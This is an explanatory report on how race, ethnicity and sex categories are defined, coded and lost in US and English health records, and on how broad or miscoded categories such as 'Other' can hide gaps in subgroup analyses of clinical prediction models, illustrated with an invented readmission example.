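# Race, ethnicity and gender categories in electronic health records, and what finer ones change in subgroup analyses of clinical models

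## What do health records say about race, ethnicity and gender, and what is a subgroup analysis?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a clinic or hospital's digital file of a patient's details, diagnoses, tests and treatment. In the United States, it usually has fields for the patient's race, ethnicity and sex. Researchers and hospitals use these fields to test whether a clinical model works as well for one group of patients as for another. A clinical model is any rule, equation or machine-learning system that estimates a patient's risk or suggests a decision. A subgroup analysis measures the model's performance separately for each group. It can't distinguish between groups that the record puts in one category.

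### The fields in a US record

HL7, a standards organisation, publishes the *US Core Implementation Guide*, a specification for exchanging records between US health systems. Version 8.0.0 includes an invented example patient, Amy V. Baxter, born in 1987. Her demographic entries are as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Race, broad category | White; American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian |
| Race, detailed | Shoshone; Filipino |
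| Race, free text | Mixed |
| Ethnicity, broad category | Hispanic or Latino |
| Ethnicity, detailed | Dominican; Mexican |
| Sex | Female |
| Tribal affiliation | Shoshone, not enrolled |
| Language | Spanish preferred; interpreter needed |

Few real records are this full. HL7's current version, 9.0.0, offers five broad race categories, taken from a 1997 federal standard: White, Asian, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. It also has more than 900 detailed codes, each already assigned to one of the five categories, so "Filipino" always counts as "Asian". Conforming systems must be able to handle the broad category and a plain-text description, but support for the detailed codes is optional. A hospital can therefore follow the standard without ever recording anything more specific than "Asian".

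Ethnicity has a separate field with only two broad answers, "Hispanic or Latino" and "Not Hispanic or Latino", and HL7 again makes the detailed codes optional. The sex field in HL7's *Patient example* for version 9 holds only the sex that someone documented on a particular occasion. An older edition of the Baxter record, which HL7 published with version 6.1.0, also had a line for gender identity, filled in as "Unknown", but the 8.0.0 record does not include that line.

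This is a format for exchanging data, and hospitals differ in what they collect. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes a project that pools the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients from several sites. Every site used the two standard ethnicity options, but some offered over 100 subcategories. Some had a "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick every race that applied. Amy Baxter would be recorded under one category at the first kind of hospital and three at the second, and an analyst who needs each patient in one row of a table would have to decide whether to count her as Hispanic, Asian, multiracial or "Other".

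### Race, ethnicity, origin, ancestry, sex and gender

The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct that people devised to describe and rank others. It defines ethnicity in terms of people from a similar national or regional background who share cultural, historical and social experience, and often a language. The 1997 US standard recognised only one ethnicity, Hispanic or Latino, whereas Canada's 2021 census asked for "ethnic or cultural origins" and linked to a list of more than 500 examples.

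National origin is a term of law. The definition in eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions*, part of the federal rule against discrimination in health care, covers the place a person or their ancestors came from, and also the physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. (The eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations.)

Genetic ancestry refers to the populations from which a person's DNA descends. Geneticists estimate it by comparing genomes, and the result depends on how far back they look. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) points out that people living in Europe today trace much of their genetic ancestry to central Asia and the Middle East only 8,000 years ago, and to Africa before that. Two people who tick the same race box may have quite different genetic ancestry.

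*Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (National Academies, 2022) defines sex by bodily traits, including genitals, gonads, chromosomes and hormones, and gender by a person's identity, how they express it, and what their culture expects of them. Medical staff usually assign sex at birth from the external genitals alone. The National Academies report also found that most data-collection forms combine sex and gender in one question. Gender-diverse people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, then have to guess which one to report.

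Scholars treat race as a social category partly because the categories change over time, and so do people's answers. The list of races on the US census has changed nearly every decade since 1790; "mulatto", "Mexican" and "Hindu" were each added and later removed. Early in the twentieth century, many Americans thought of Italians, Jews and the Irish as separate races. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) cites an examination of five surveys that asked the same adults about their race several years apart. About 4% of people who had first answered White or Black later gave a different race, compared with 12% of Asian respondents, 20% of Hispanic respondents, 52% of those who had reported mixed race and 73% of those who had chosen "other".

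Genetic evidence supports the same view, since any two humans are about 99.9% identical in their DNA. But the 2025 National Academies committee reported no consensus on whether race is "biologically meaningless", or on whether doctors should use it in medical decisions.

A social category can still greatly affect how a clinical model performs. In the United States, race is correlated with where people live, what they are exposed to and how others treat them, all of which affect the data a model learns from. For example, the 2023 National Academies committee noted that if families of one ancestry more often live in homes with lead paint, their genetic markers will appear to be associated with poor growth in children, although the lead is the cause. A model that has learned such a pattern may perform poorly where the pattern does not hold.

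The committee also drew on the sociologist Wendy Roth, who distinguishes several meanings of "race", including how people identify themselves, which box they tick when the options are few, and what race an observer assumes they are. Someone who identifies as Asian and white may tick only "white", and a stranger may assume they are Asian. An EHR entry of "White" looks the same whether the patient chose it or a clerk guessed.

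### A subgroup analysis with invented patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will make an unplanned return within 30 days of going home. The model estimates each patient's risk as a percentage and flags everyone at 30% or above. Staff then call the flagged patients to check on them. The 300 patients in this table are invented.

| | Patients | Returned | Returned, flagged | Did not return | Did not return, flagged | Average predicted risk |
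|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 40 | 32 | 160 | 16 | 20% |
| Group B | 100 | 20 | 12 | 80 | 16 | 15% |
| Everyone | 300 | 60 | 44 | 240 | 32 | 18.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 80% in group A (32 of 40) and 60% in group B (12 of 20). The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses, which is 20% in group A and 40% in group B.

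The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 16 out of 160 in group A (10%) and 16 out of 80 in group B (20%). Both groups have the same number of false positives, but the rate is twice as high in group B because it has half as many patients without the outcome.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happened. In group A, the average predicted risk was 20%, and 40 of 200 patients (20%) came back. In group B, the average predicted risk was 15% but 20% came back, so the model underestimated the group's risk by a quarter. A fuller check compares predicted and observed risk separately for low-risk and high-risk patients, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Some researchers summarize the comparison as the slope of a line plotting observed against predicted risk. If the line starts at zero, a slope below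 1 means the model overestimates risk.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate both depend on the 30% cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the model catches more of the patients who will return but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the C statistic) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that the model ranks every such pair correctly. Calculating the AUROC requires each patient's predicted risk, which the table does not include. Statisticians call this ability to rank patients "discrimination", which is unrelated to the legal meaning of the word.

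Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every predicted risk in group B would not change the order of its patients, so the group's AUROC would stay the same. But fewer of those patients would reach 30%, and staff would miss more of the ones who were about to come back. A study that reports only an AUROC for each group can overlook this failure.

The bottom row shows why the results are split by group. Across all 300 patients, the sensitivity is 73% and the average prediction is within two percentage points of the actual rate. That row alone gives no reason to suspect that the model misses two in five of the returning patients in group B. How much this matters depends on what staff do with a flag. Here a missed patient goes without a telephone call and perhaps an early warning, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, so most hospitals would presumably worry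 more about the missed patients in group B than about the extra false alarms.

### Why hospitals and researchers run these analyses, and how they choose the groups

The most obvious reason for a subgroup analysis is to find such gaps before they harm patients. A model can have a gap even if race is not one of its inputs, because other inputs can carry the same information or be less reliable for some patients. Tsalidis and colleagues note that developers may use race and ethnicity data after training solely to look for differences in performance.

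The second reason is legal. Section 92.210 of the federal health rule (eCFR) forbids hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper scoring charts as well as AI. These organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify any tool that uses race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The section does not mention subgroup analysis, but it is hard to see how a hospital could judge that risk without one.

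Discrimination law has also shaped what researchers measure. A policy has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms one protected group more than others, regardless of intent. Under the 80% rule, a rough test from US employment regulation, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. Fairness researchers have borrowed this test for algorithms. The invented model would pass because it flags 24% of group A and 28% of group B, and the first rate is about 86% of the second. But it misses twice the share of returning patients in group B as in group A. In 2026, a final rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services dropped disparate impact as a way to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

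Studies tend to choose groups that match legally protected categories. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare AI studies from 2020 to 2024 that assessed fairness between groups. Of these, 66 (90%) defined at least some groups by demographic variables. Sex appeared in 49 studies (67%), race or ethnicity in 47 (64%) and age in 26 (36%). Only 14 (19%) used socioeconomic variables such as income or insurance, 10 (14%) used clinical ones such as disease status, and 4 (5%) used features of the institution or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. No study looked at disability, which is also legally protected.

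The reviewers searched only PubMed Central and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so these percentages describe studies by researchers who already had fairness in mind. They cannot be used to estimate how many healthcare AI studies run no subgroup analysis at all. The reviewers also counted race and ethnicity as one variable, regardless of how many groups a study compared. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an earlier review of 60 papers from a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. That review found 14 different racial classification schemes, none of which matched the US census, and the papers often justified their choice of scheme by the data available.

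They argue that demographic groups, however well chosen, are not enough. They cite an evaluation of a breast-cancer screening system, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups defined by imaging and pathology findings. At Stanford Health Care, they also asked patients, clinicians and developers which groups three AI tools might serve poorly, and identified 11. One was patients on dialysis, whose laboratory values fluctuate, which might cause errors in a tool that predicts which blood tests are unnecessary. Another was patients with limited English, whom none of the 73 studies had examined. Most of these groups came from concerns raised in interviews rather than measured differences in performance, so they are better treated as groups to check.

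One of the 11 groups, young Black athletes, combines race with age and sport. A heart tracing that would suggest disease in someone of Northern European ancestry can be normal in such a patient, and a result for "Black patients" as a whole could easily hide the difference. Any broad category could hide differences in this way. Suppose that group B in the table were "Asian", and that half of its 20 returning patients were Filipino and half Chinese. The table would look the same whether the eight patients the model missed were split evenly between Filipino and Chinese patients or were all Filipino, so the analysis could miss a problem concentrated among Filipino patients.

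## Why are the race and ethnicity categories so broad?

The US government devised categories such as "Asian" in the 1970s so that its agencies could count people in the same way, mainly to enforce civil rights law. Payment and software rules later brought these categories into health records. The software rules also allowed for far more detail but did not require hospitals to collect it. The detail that a hospital does collect can be lost before the data reach a researcher.

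### The federal standard of 1977

From the 1960s, federal agencies used data on race and ethnicity to enforce civil rights laws on education, employment, housing, voting and health care, and they needed figures they could compare and combine. In June 1974 a committee of 25 federal officials began writing shared definitions, and several agencies then tested the draft for at least a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) report *Recommendations From the Interagency Committee* (1997). OMB, the White House office that sets standards for federal statistics, issued the categories in May 1977 as Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15).

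OMB's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) defined most of the categories by geography. "Asian or Pacific Islander" covered people with origins in the Pacific Islands or anywhere in Asia from Pakistan to Japan, so it grouped Vietnamese, Pakistani and Samoan people together. OMB warned that the classifications were not "scientific or anthropological in nature". The definitions did not consider whether people in the same category had similar health risks.

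The Hispanic category had a separate origin in a 1976 law, in which Congress called for economic and social statistics on people of Spanish origin or descent. OMB defined "Hispanic" by culture or origin, "regardless of race", and preferred that agencies ask about it in its own question. It also allowed a combined question, in which the other options included "Black, not of Hispanic origin" and "White, not of Hispanic origin". A Black Puerto Rican would count as both Black and Hispanic on a form with two questions, but only as Hispanic on a form with the combined one.

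### The revision of 1997

In 1988, OMB proposed adding an "Other" category to the standard and letting everyone identify their own race and ethnicity. It dropped the proposal after objections from large corporations and several federal agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services. Critics argued that the existing data were adequate, and that new categories would be expensive and would break continuity with old statistics. Some members of minority communities feared that the change would reduce the official counts of their populations.

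Criticism of the categories grew after the 1990 census, as immigration and interracial marriage made the population more diverse. OMB began a new review with more than 30 agencies in 1993 and announced the result in *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997).

| | 1977 standard | 1997 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Races | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Five instead of four: "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" became separate, and "Black" became "Black or African American" |
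| Ethnicities | Hispanic origin; Not of Hispanic origin | Hispanic or Latino; Not Hispanic or Latino |
| People of mixed origin | One category, chosen by how the person's community sees them | One or more races |
| Question format | Two questions preferred, one allowed | Two questions, with the Hispanic one first; a combined question where people cannot report for themselves |
| More detailed groups | Allowed if they fit within the categories above | Encouraged if they fit within the categories above |

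Public pressure influenced the categories. The review committee had recommended keeping Native Hawaiians in "Asian or Pacific Islander", but about 7,000 people sent in preprinted postcards asking to move them to the American Indian category, as another indigenous people. OMB instead split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two. It declined to add a category for Cape Verdeans. It also declined to add one for Arabs and Middle Easterners, because the people who asked for it could not agree on whom it should cover. One of the review's principles was to keep the number of standard categories "manageable".

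The new definition of "Asian" named Vietnam, but only as an example. OMB (2024) has since revised the standard again, combining the race and ethnicity questions, adding a Middle Eastern or North African category and requiring more detail by default. But HL7's current format for exchanging records still uses the 1997 categories.

### How the standard reached hospital software

SPD 15 set rules for federal agencies' statistics, but not for hospitals' records. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to collect race and ethnicity, but Hudson and colleagues note that it only encourages them to use the federal categories.

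Federal money had more influence. Under a programme called Meaningful Use, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid (CMS) paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs and use them in specified ways, which included asking patients directly about their race, ethnicity and preferred language. According to *Aggregation of Asian-American subgroups masks meaningful differences in health and health risks* (Gordon, Lin and colleagues, 2019), CMS wanted health care organisations to use the answers to find and reduce disparities. But it accepted a single "Asian" category, even though a 2009 Institute of Medicine report had recommended that EHRs capture more detailed groups.

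To qualify for the payments, hospitals and doctors had to use EHR software that met federal certification criteria, which required support for finer categories. The government's guide to the relevant criterion, *Patient demographics and observations* (2024), says that certified software must let staff record every race and ethnicity a patient reports, using any of more than 900 codes, and must be able to convert each code into a 1997 category. However, the developer decides how many options appear on the screen, and the guide sets no minimum. The criterion also doesn't require hospitals to use the detailed codes. Since 2017, developers have simply attested that their product complies.

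The codes come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Certification required the March 2000 edition, and developers had until December 31, 2025 to move to a July 2021 edition, according to the *Criteria Updates Quick Reference* (2025) from ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme.

### How the CDC code set works

CDC's *Race and Ethnicity Code Set Version 1.0* (2000) has one table for race and another for ethnicity. CDC built the detailed entries from answers that people gave in a 1998 rehearsal for the 2000 census, and acknowledged that the entries did not cover every group. Each entry has a permanent number, which carries no meaning, and a code that shows its place in a hierarchy. CDC can change the second code when the hierarchy changes. The entries and their codes are listed in *Race Ethnicity CodeSet* (2000).

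| Entry | Permanent number | Place in hierarchy | Broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2047-9 | R2.19 | Asian |
| Iranian | 2121-2 | R5.02.003 | White |
| Costa Rican | 2156-8 | E1.03.001 | Hispanic or Latino |
| Dominican (race table) | 2069-3 | R3.06 | Black or African American |
| Dominican (ethnicity table) | 2184-0 | E1.08 | Hispanic or Latino |

In "R2.19", R stands for the race table, 2 for Asian and 19 for Vietnamese. To "roll up" the entry into a broad category, software drops everything after "R2" and stores the code for Asian, 2028-9. This cannot be reversed, because 24 detailed entries roll up to the same Asian code.

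"Dominican" appears in both tables because race and Hispanic ethnicity are separate questions. If a clerk picks the entry in the race table, it classifies the patient as Black without recording whether they are Hispanic, while the entry in the ethnicity table classifies them as Hispanic without recording their race.

The hierarchy is also uneven. "Costa Rican" belongs to "Central American", which belongs to "Hispanic or Latino", so an analyst with too few Costa Rican patients can move up one level and still have a fairly specific group. The Asian section has no middle level. "Vietnamese" is directly under "Asian", so analysts who want a group such as "Southeast Asian" have to define it themselves.

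The table has 26 detailed entries for Pacific Islanders, 20 for White people and 18 for Black people. American Indian and Alaska Native groups take up most of the rest. CDC (2024) overhauled those entries in version 1.3 and left nearly everything else unchanged, apart from adding "Somali" under Black or African American. All the changes CDC (2026) lists for version 1.4 are to American Indian and Alaska Native entries. CDC said in 2024 that it planned to adopt the new federal categories in future work.

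### One patient's answer, from the front desk to the results

Suppose a patient, Mrs Pham, describes herself as Vietnamese. Her answer has to pass through six steps before it can be used in a subgroup analysis, and it can lose detail at any of them.

A front-desk clerk may give an Asian patient a form that offers only the five federal race categories, and she ticks "Asian". Or the clerk may not ask her. Hudson and colleagues cite earlier work on places with lax collection standards, where clerks judged race by looking at the patient.

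If Mrs Pham does say "Vietnamese", the clerk may not be able to record it. The software can store the code for Vietnamese, but the hospital's pick-list may show only the broad categories. In that case the clerk chooses "Asian", which is correct but less specific than her answer.

Suppose instead that the pick-list does include "Vietnamese". The EHR now stores the code for Vietnamese (2047-9) and can derive the broader code for Asian (2028-9) from it. Both codes are accurate, but reports and data feeds that use only the broad code will show her as Asian, even though the hospital has her full answer.

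Researchers who pool records from many hospitals first convert them to a shared format, and the main US formats treat race differently. HL7's US Core is the American version of FHIR, a more general standard. OMOP is a database design that research groups in many countries use for observational studies. PCORnet, a US network of health systems, has its own design.

| Format | How it stores race | Mrs Pham | A patient who is Asian and White |
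|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR US Core | One or more broad categories, plus optional detailed codes | "Asian", plus "Vietnamese" if the sending system supports it | Both races |
| OMOP, version 5 | One race field, which accepts broad or detailed codes | "Vietnamese" or "Asian", depending on who wrote the conversion | One race or none in the main field |
| PCORnet, version 6 | One race field with the five federal races, "multiple race" and codes for other or missing answers | "Asian" | "Multiple race" |

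OMOP and PCORnet have a spare field for the hospital's original entry, so "Vietnamese" may be kept there as text. But hospitals may record it differently, as "Vietnamese", "VIET" or a local number, and an analyst has to standardize these entries before using them. US Core can carry the most information, but a receiving system may read only the broad category. Kids First DRC's *Kids First Implementation Guide*, a FHIR specification for paediatric research data, likewise keeps 917 detailed race codes in a separate list from the five broad ones.

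A researcher rarely receives the whole database. A data manager prepares an extract with the columns the researcher requested, and if the researcher asked for "race", the extract may contain only the broad field. The manager may also remove detailed groups because a 90-year-old Vietnamese woman in a small town, for example, might be easy to identify.

The analyst makes the last decision about how broad the categories are. Gordon and colleagues studied 1.4 million members of the health plan Kaiser Permanente Northern California, aged 45 to 84. Although they wanted to show differences between Asian groups, they combined people with origins in Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore, Myanmar and Malaysia into one "Southeast Asian" group of 30,910. A patient with origins in Vietnam would belong to this group unless she were ethnically Chinese, in which case she would be counted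 as Chinese. A study with fewer patients would probably have classified her only as "Asian" or "Other".

### Detail that nobody asked for and detail that somebody discarded

Detail lost in the first two steps is harder to recover than detail lost in the other four. If the form or the pick-list offered only "Asian", the hospital has no record that Mrs Pham is Vietnamese. Someone has to ask her again, and patients who have died or moved away will never answer. If the detail was lost during conversion, extraction or analysis, her answer is still in the hospital's EHR, and a data manager can produce a more detailed file without contacting any patients.

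An analyst who sees only the code 2028-9 ("Asian") can't tell whether the patient preferred that category, the clerk had no other option, or a program rolled up a more detailed code. One way to find out is to count the distinct race codes in the hospital's original table. If it contains thousands of patients coded as Asian and none coded as Vietnamese, Filipino or Chinese, the hospital almost certainly never stored that detail. If the detailed codes are there but missing from the research file, the conversion or the extract removed them.

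At Kaiser, some of the detail existed outside the EHR, in clinical, research and operational questionnaires whose answers had never been added to it. Even with these questionnaires, Gordon and colleagues had self-reported information for only 60% of the people they classified as Southeast Asian and 51% of those they classified as South Asian, compared with 83% of Filipinos. They classified the rest by surname.

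### The case for a few broad categories

The categories were originally broad so that every agency could count the same groups and compare its figures with other agencies' and with its own from ten years earlier. This matters especially for rates, which can combine counts from different sources. To calculate a death rate for Vietnamese Americans, an agency divides the number of deaths on death certificates, which a funeral director or doctor often fills in, by the population in the census, where people describe themselves. If people are classified differently in the two sources, the rate is wrong, and this is more likely with narrow categories than with broad ones.

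This matters less for a subgroup analysis of a clinical model, because both counts behind a model's sensitivity come from the same records. A hospital can calculate sensitivity for Vietnamese patients even if no other organisation defines the group exactly the same way, although it will then struggle to compare its result with another hospital's.

Small numbers are a more serious problem. The 1977 standard already allowed agencies not to use its categories when a sample was too small to give reliable results for the smaller groups. Letting people choose several races added to the problem, because five races give 31 possible answers and the Hispanic question doubles that to 62, even without more detailed groups. Gordon and colleagues attribute the scarcity of published statistics on Asian Americans partly to surveys with too few Asian respondents.

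Small groups also raise privacy concerns. Under the 1997 standard, agencies were to produce as much detail as possible, but not to present detailed categories if doing so would compromise confidentiality or data quality. A table that shows three Hmong patients at a clinic, one of them with HIV, could reveal that patient's diagnosis to anyone who knows the families.

Finally, short forms are quicker to fill in and cheaper to process. The principles of the 1997 review included considering the burden on respondents and the public and private cost of any change. A hospital that changes its form also has to update its software and retrain its clerks.

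Most of these reasons concern how to publish data, and do little to justify not collecting finer detail. An organisation that recorded "Vietnamese" can report "Asian" for comparability, sample size or privacy, but one that recorded only "Asian" can't recover the detail. Only the length of the form and the cost of collection are reasons to ask patients for less detail. OMB treated the broad categories as a minimum. Under both versions of the standard, agencies needed OMB's approval to use less detail in civil rights reports, but not to use more. The minimum became normal practice largely because Meaningful Use accepted it, and because the certification rules covered what software could store and left hospitals to decide what staff asked.

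### England's ethnic group codes

England's national standard divides people differently. The National Health Service (NHS) asks one question about ethnic group and has no separate question for Hispanic origin. Its standard has 16 categories taken from the 2001 census, plus one for "not stated".

| Heading | Categories |
|---|---|
| White | British; Irish; any other White background |
| Mixed | White and Black Caribbean; White and Black African; White and Asian; any other mixed background |
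| Asian or Asian British | Indian; Pakistani; Bangladeshi; any other Asian background |
| Black or Black British | Caribbean; African; any other Black background |
| Other ethnic groups | Chinese; any other ethnic group |

The English standard has separate categories for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese patients, who would all be "Asian" under the five US race categories. It also lists three specific mixed backgrounds, whereas the US standard lets people tick several boxes. The English approach gives each patient a single code, which is easier to analyse, but a patient with a Chinese mother and a Black Caribbean father has to be coded as "any other mixed background".

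As in the United States, local systems can hold far more detail than the national standard. *Qualitative interviews to understand methods and systems used to collect ethnicity information* (Quayle, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that general practitioners' software offered 489 ethnicity codes in April 2022. An earlier study had found 83 in an older coding system. Some of the codes mix ethnicity with religion or country of birth.

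Quayle and colleagues interviewed 22 people who worked with three NHS data sources. In all three, they found local services that collected more detailed categories than they had to submit, because the census categories did not suit their populations. Converting the records to the national standard removes that detail. Interviews can show where detail is lost, but not how often.

The conversion is also less orderly than in the United States, where CDC assigns every detailed code to a broad category in advance. Some English hospital systems automatically link each local category to a census one. But for general practice data, national staff had to create the links after the records arrived, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One participant described this work as a "mapping eyeball exercise" and thought that some codes had probably been put in "other" when a more specific category might have fit.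 Quayle and colleagues suggest a shared hierarchy for all data sources, flexible enough to include the different codes that local services use.

A hierarchy would make the conversion consistent, but it would not help Mrs Pham. Even if her English doctor recorded her as Vietnamese, the national data would place her in an "any other" category, because none of its 16 categories is specifically for Vietnamese people. An Indian patient at the same practice would still be recorded as Indian in the national data.

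## Who is recorded as Other, unknown or multiracial, and how often is the record wrong?

The people recorded as "Other" may have little in common, though a table of results lists them as one group. Some chose it because nothing else on the form fitted. Others would have picked a standard category, but a clerk or a conversion program put them in "Other". The standard categories contain mistakes too, and all of these errors carry over into any subgroup analysis.

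### How patients end up in "Other"

Many patients find no option that fits. Under the 1997 US standard, the race question has no Hispanic option. *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation* (Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues, 2016) cites a Pew survey in which two-thirds of Hispanic adults said they see being Hispanic as part of their racial background. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* compared US military records with a questionnaire that let people write in an answer. Of 193 write-in answers from people who chose "Other", 128 were Hispanic or probably Hispanic, such as "Mexican" or "Puerto Rican".

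Middle Eastern patients have a similar problem, because the 1997 standard counts them as White. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents at Michigan's three largest children's health systems to state their child's race, then checked the child's record. Two of the systems had a "Middle Eastern or North African" option. At one, parents gave that answer for 51 children, but the records listed 8 of them as Middle Eastern, 33 as White, 8 as "Other" and 2 with no race. At the other, the record was right for 35 of 62 such children.

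A record may also allow only one race for a patient who has several. In the records that the company Optum sells to researchers, the race field had four values: "Asian", "African American", "Caucasian" and "Other/Unknown". Vititoe, Easthausen and colleagues (2022), in *Describing characteristics and treatment patterns of patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, thought that "Other/Unknown" probably included multiracial patients, as well as American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

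One NHS interviewee in Quayle and colleagues' study said that staff who were unsure about a patient's answer usually guessed the patient's ethnicity from where they were born. Another suspected that staff were less likely to ask people who looked White British.

Admission clerks may record a patient's race as unknown rather than guess. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital near Washington, Magaña López and colleagues compared what patients told researchers with what clerks had entered. Fifty-five Hispanic patients called themselves White, but the record listed only 7 Hispanic patients as White. The researchers combined "Other" and "Unknown" because the clerks' form offered "Unknown" but not "Other". This combined group included 56 Hispanic patients by self-report and 103 in the record. Non-Hispanic patients showed no such difference. The researchers had already noticed that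 Hispanic participants often skipped the race question or were unsure how to answer it, which may be why clerks entered "Unknown" so often.

Finally, a program may be unable to convert a hospital's code into a shared research format, even when the patient gave a standard answer.

### Half of the Hispanic patients in a national COVID-19 database

In mid-2021, the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), an NIH-funded database, held the records of 6.5 million people tested for COVID-19, from 56 health care institutions that used four data formats. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2022), in *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity*, compared the converted race entries with the codes the institutions had originally sent. After conversion, 20.7% of patients had no entry in any of the five standard race categories. The second most common race entry in the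 whole database, after "White", was "No matching concept".

Hispanic patients fared much worse than average. Of 773,695 Hispanic patients, 399,831 (51.7%) had no standard race. The published counts give roughly this breakdown.

| Race entry | Hispanic patients | Share of those without a standard race |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 217,476 | 54% |
| Missing | 99,853 | 25% |
| Multiracial | about 46,900 | 12% |
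| Refused | 22,683 | 6% |
| Anything else | about 12,900 | 3% |

One of the data formats, PCORnet, caused part of the problem. Some hospitals ask a single question that lists "Hispanic" among the races, and PCORnet's rules convert that answer to "Other". A patient could answer accurately and still have no usable race in the database. But PCORnet's rule can't explain why Hispanic patients also made up 21% of those who refused to give a race, compared with 12% of all patients. Cook and colleagues suspect that many of those who refused felt the standard categories didn't describe them well.

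A researcher who compares races in this database and drops everyone without a standard race will lose half of the Hispanic patients. The remaining half may not be typical, since it consists of people who accepted one of the five categories or whose hospital assigned one.

Conversion errors affected fewer people. The database failed to correctly convert 42,617 usable race entries, and 46% of these belonged to Black patients, who made up only 15% of the database. Most of these patients, 18,885 people, were listed as "Black" instead of the standard "Black or African American", so a search for the standard category would have missed them.

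When some hospitals sent more detailed categories, the database left some of their patients out of the broad one. It counted 388 Asian Indian patients as "Asian" but left out another 1,534, along with some Filipino, Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese and Japanese patients. These numbers are small beside the 185,000 patients it did count as Asian, but a hospital that starts to collect detailed groups has to check that its patients also appear in the broad one.

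"Other" in this database included people whose race the institutions had recorded correctly. NIH had put all American Indian and Alaska Native patients in that category because it had not yet consulted tribal nations about the use of their data. It did so in February 2022, after the study's data were collected.

### "Other", "unknown" and "declined"

"Other" is an answer, at least when the patient chose it. "Unknown" usually means the hospital has no answer, and "declined" usually means the patient refused to give one. The NHS equivalents are "not known" and "not stated". Staff should ask a "not known" patient again, but they don't need to ask again after a refusal, which is a valid response.

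In practice, staff confuse the two. Interviewees told Quayle and colleagues that staff sometimes entered "not stated" for patients whom nobody had asked, partly because they found the question awkward. In English hospital data, the latest entry was "not stated" for 12% of patients and "not known" for 10% (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*). Given this miscoding, the true refusal rate is probably lower than 12%.

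Analysts often merge unknown and declined entries with "Other". *Practice-Based Insights into Adult Genetics*, an analysis of more than 7,000 patients, has an "Other" group of 930. Of these, 679 were "unknown", 45 had declined to answer, and only 206 had an entry of "other" or "some other race". Any result for this group therefore mainly describes people with no recorded race.

Merging can also make the group's makeup differ between datasets. *Population-Based Estimates for the Prevalence of Multiple Sclerosis in the United States* put patients of unknown race in a "non-Hispanic other" group with Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. The share of unknowns was 0.2% in data from Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, but 7.0% in data from Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. *Using a Health Information Exchange to Characterize Changes in HIV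 Viral Load* left out patients whose race was unknown or who had declined to give it. Because the separate groups were small, it pooled Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients with a much larger number recorded as "other race".

Two of the Michigan health systems show how different the people merged into one group can be. This table gives the parents' answers for children whose record had "Other" or no race.

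| Parent's answer | System B, "Other" | System B, no race | System C, "Other" | System C, no race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 95 | 23 | 14 |
| Black | 38 | 22 | 12 | 47 |
| Asian | 13 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | not offered | not offered | 6 | 8 |
| American Indian or Pacific Islander | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 73 | 15 | 17 | 8 |
| No answer | 24 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 201 | 152 | 72 | 91 |

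Most children with no recorded race were White at system B, while about half were Black at system C. If a model performed badly for the 91 children with no recorded race at system C, the hospital would be failing many Black children, but the poor result would appear under "Other" if the hospital had merged the two groups. The "Other" entries were also unreliable. Across all three systems, the parents of only 116 of the 358 children listed as "Other" had given that answer.

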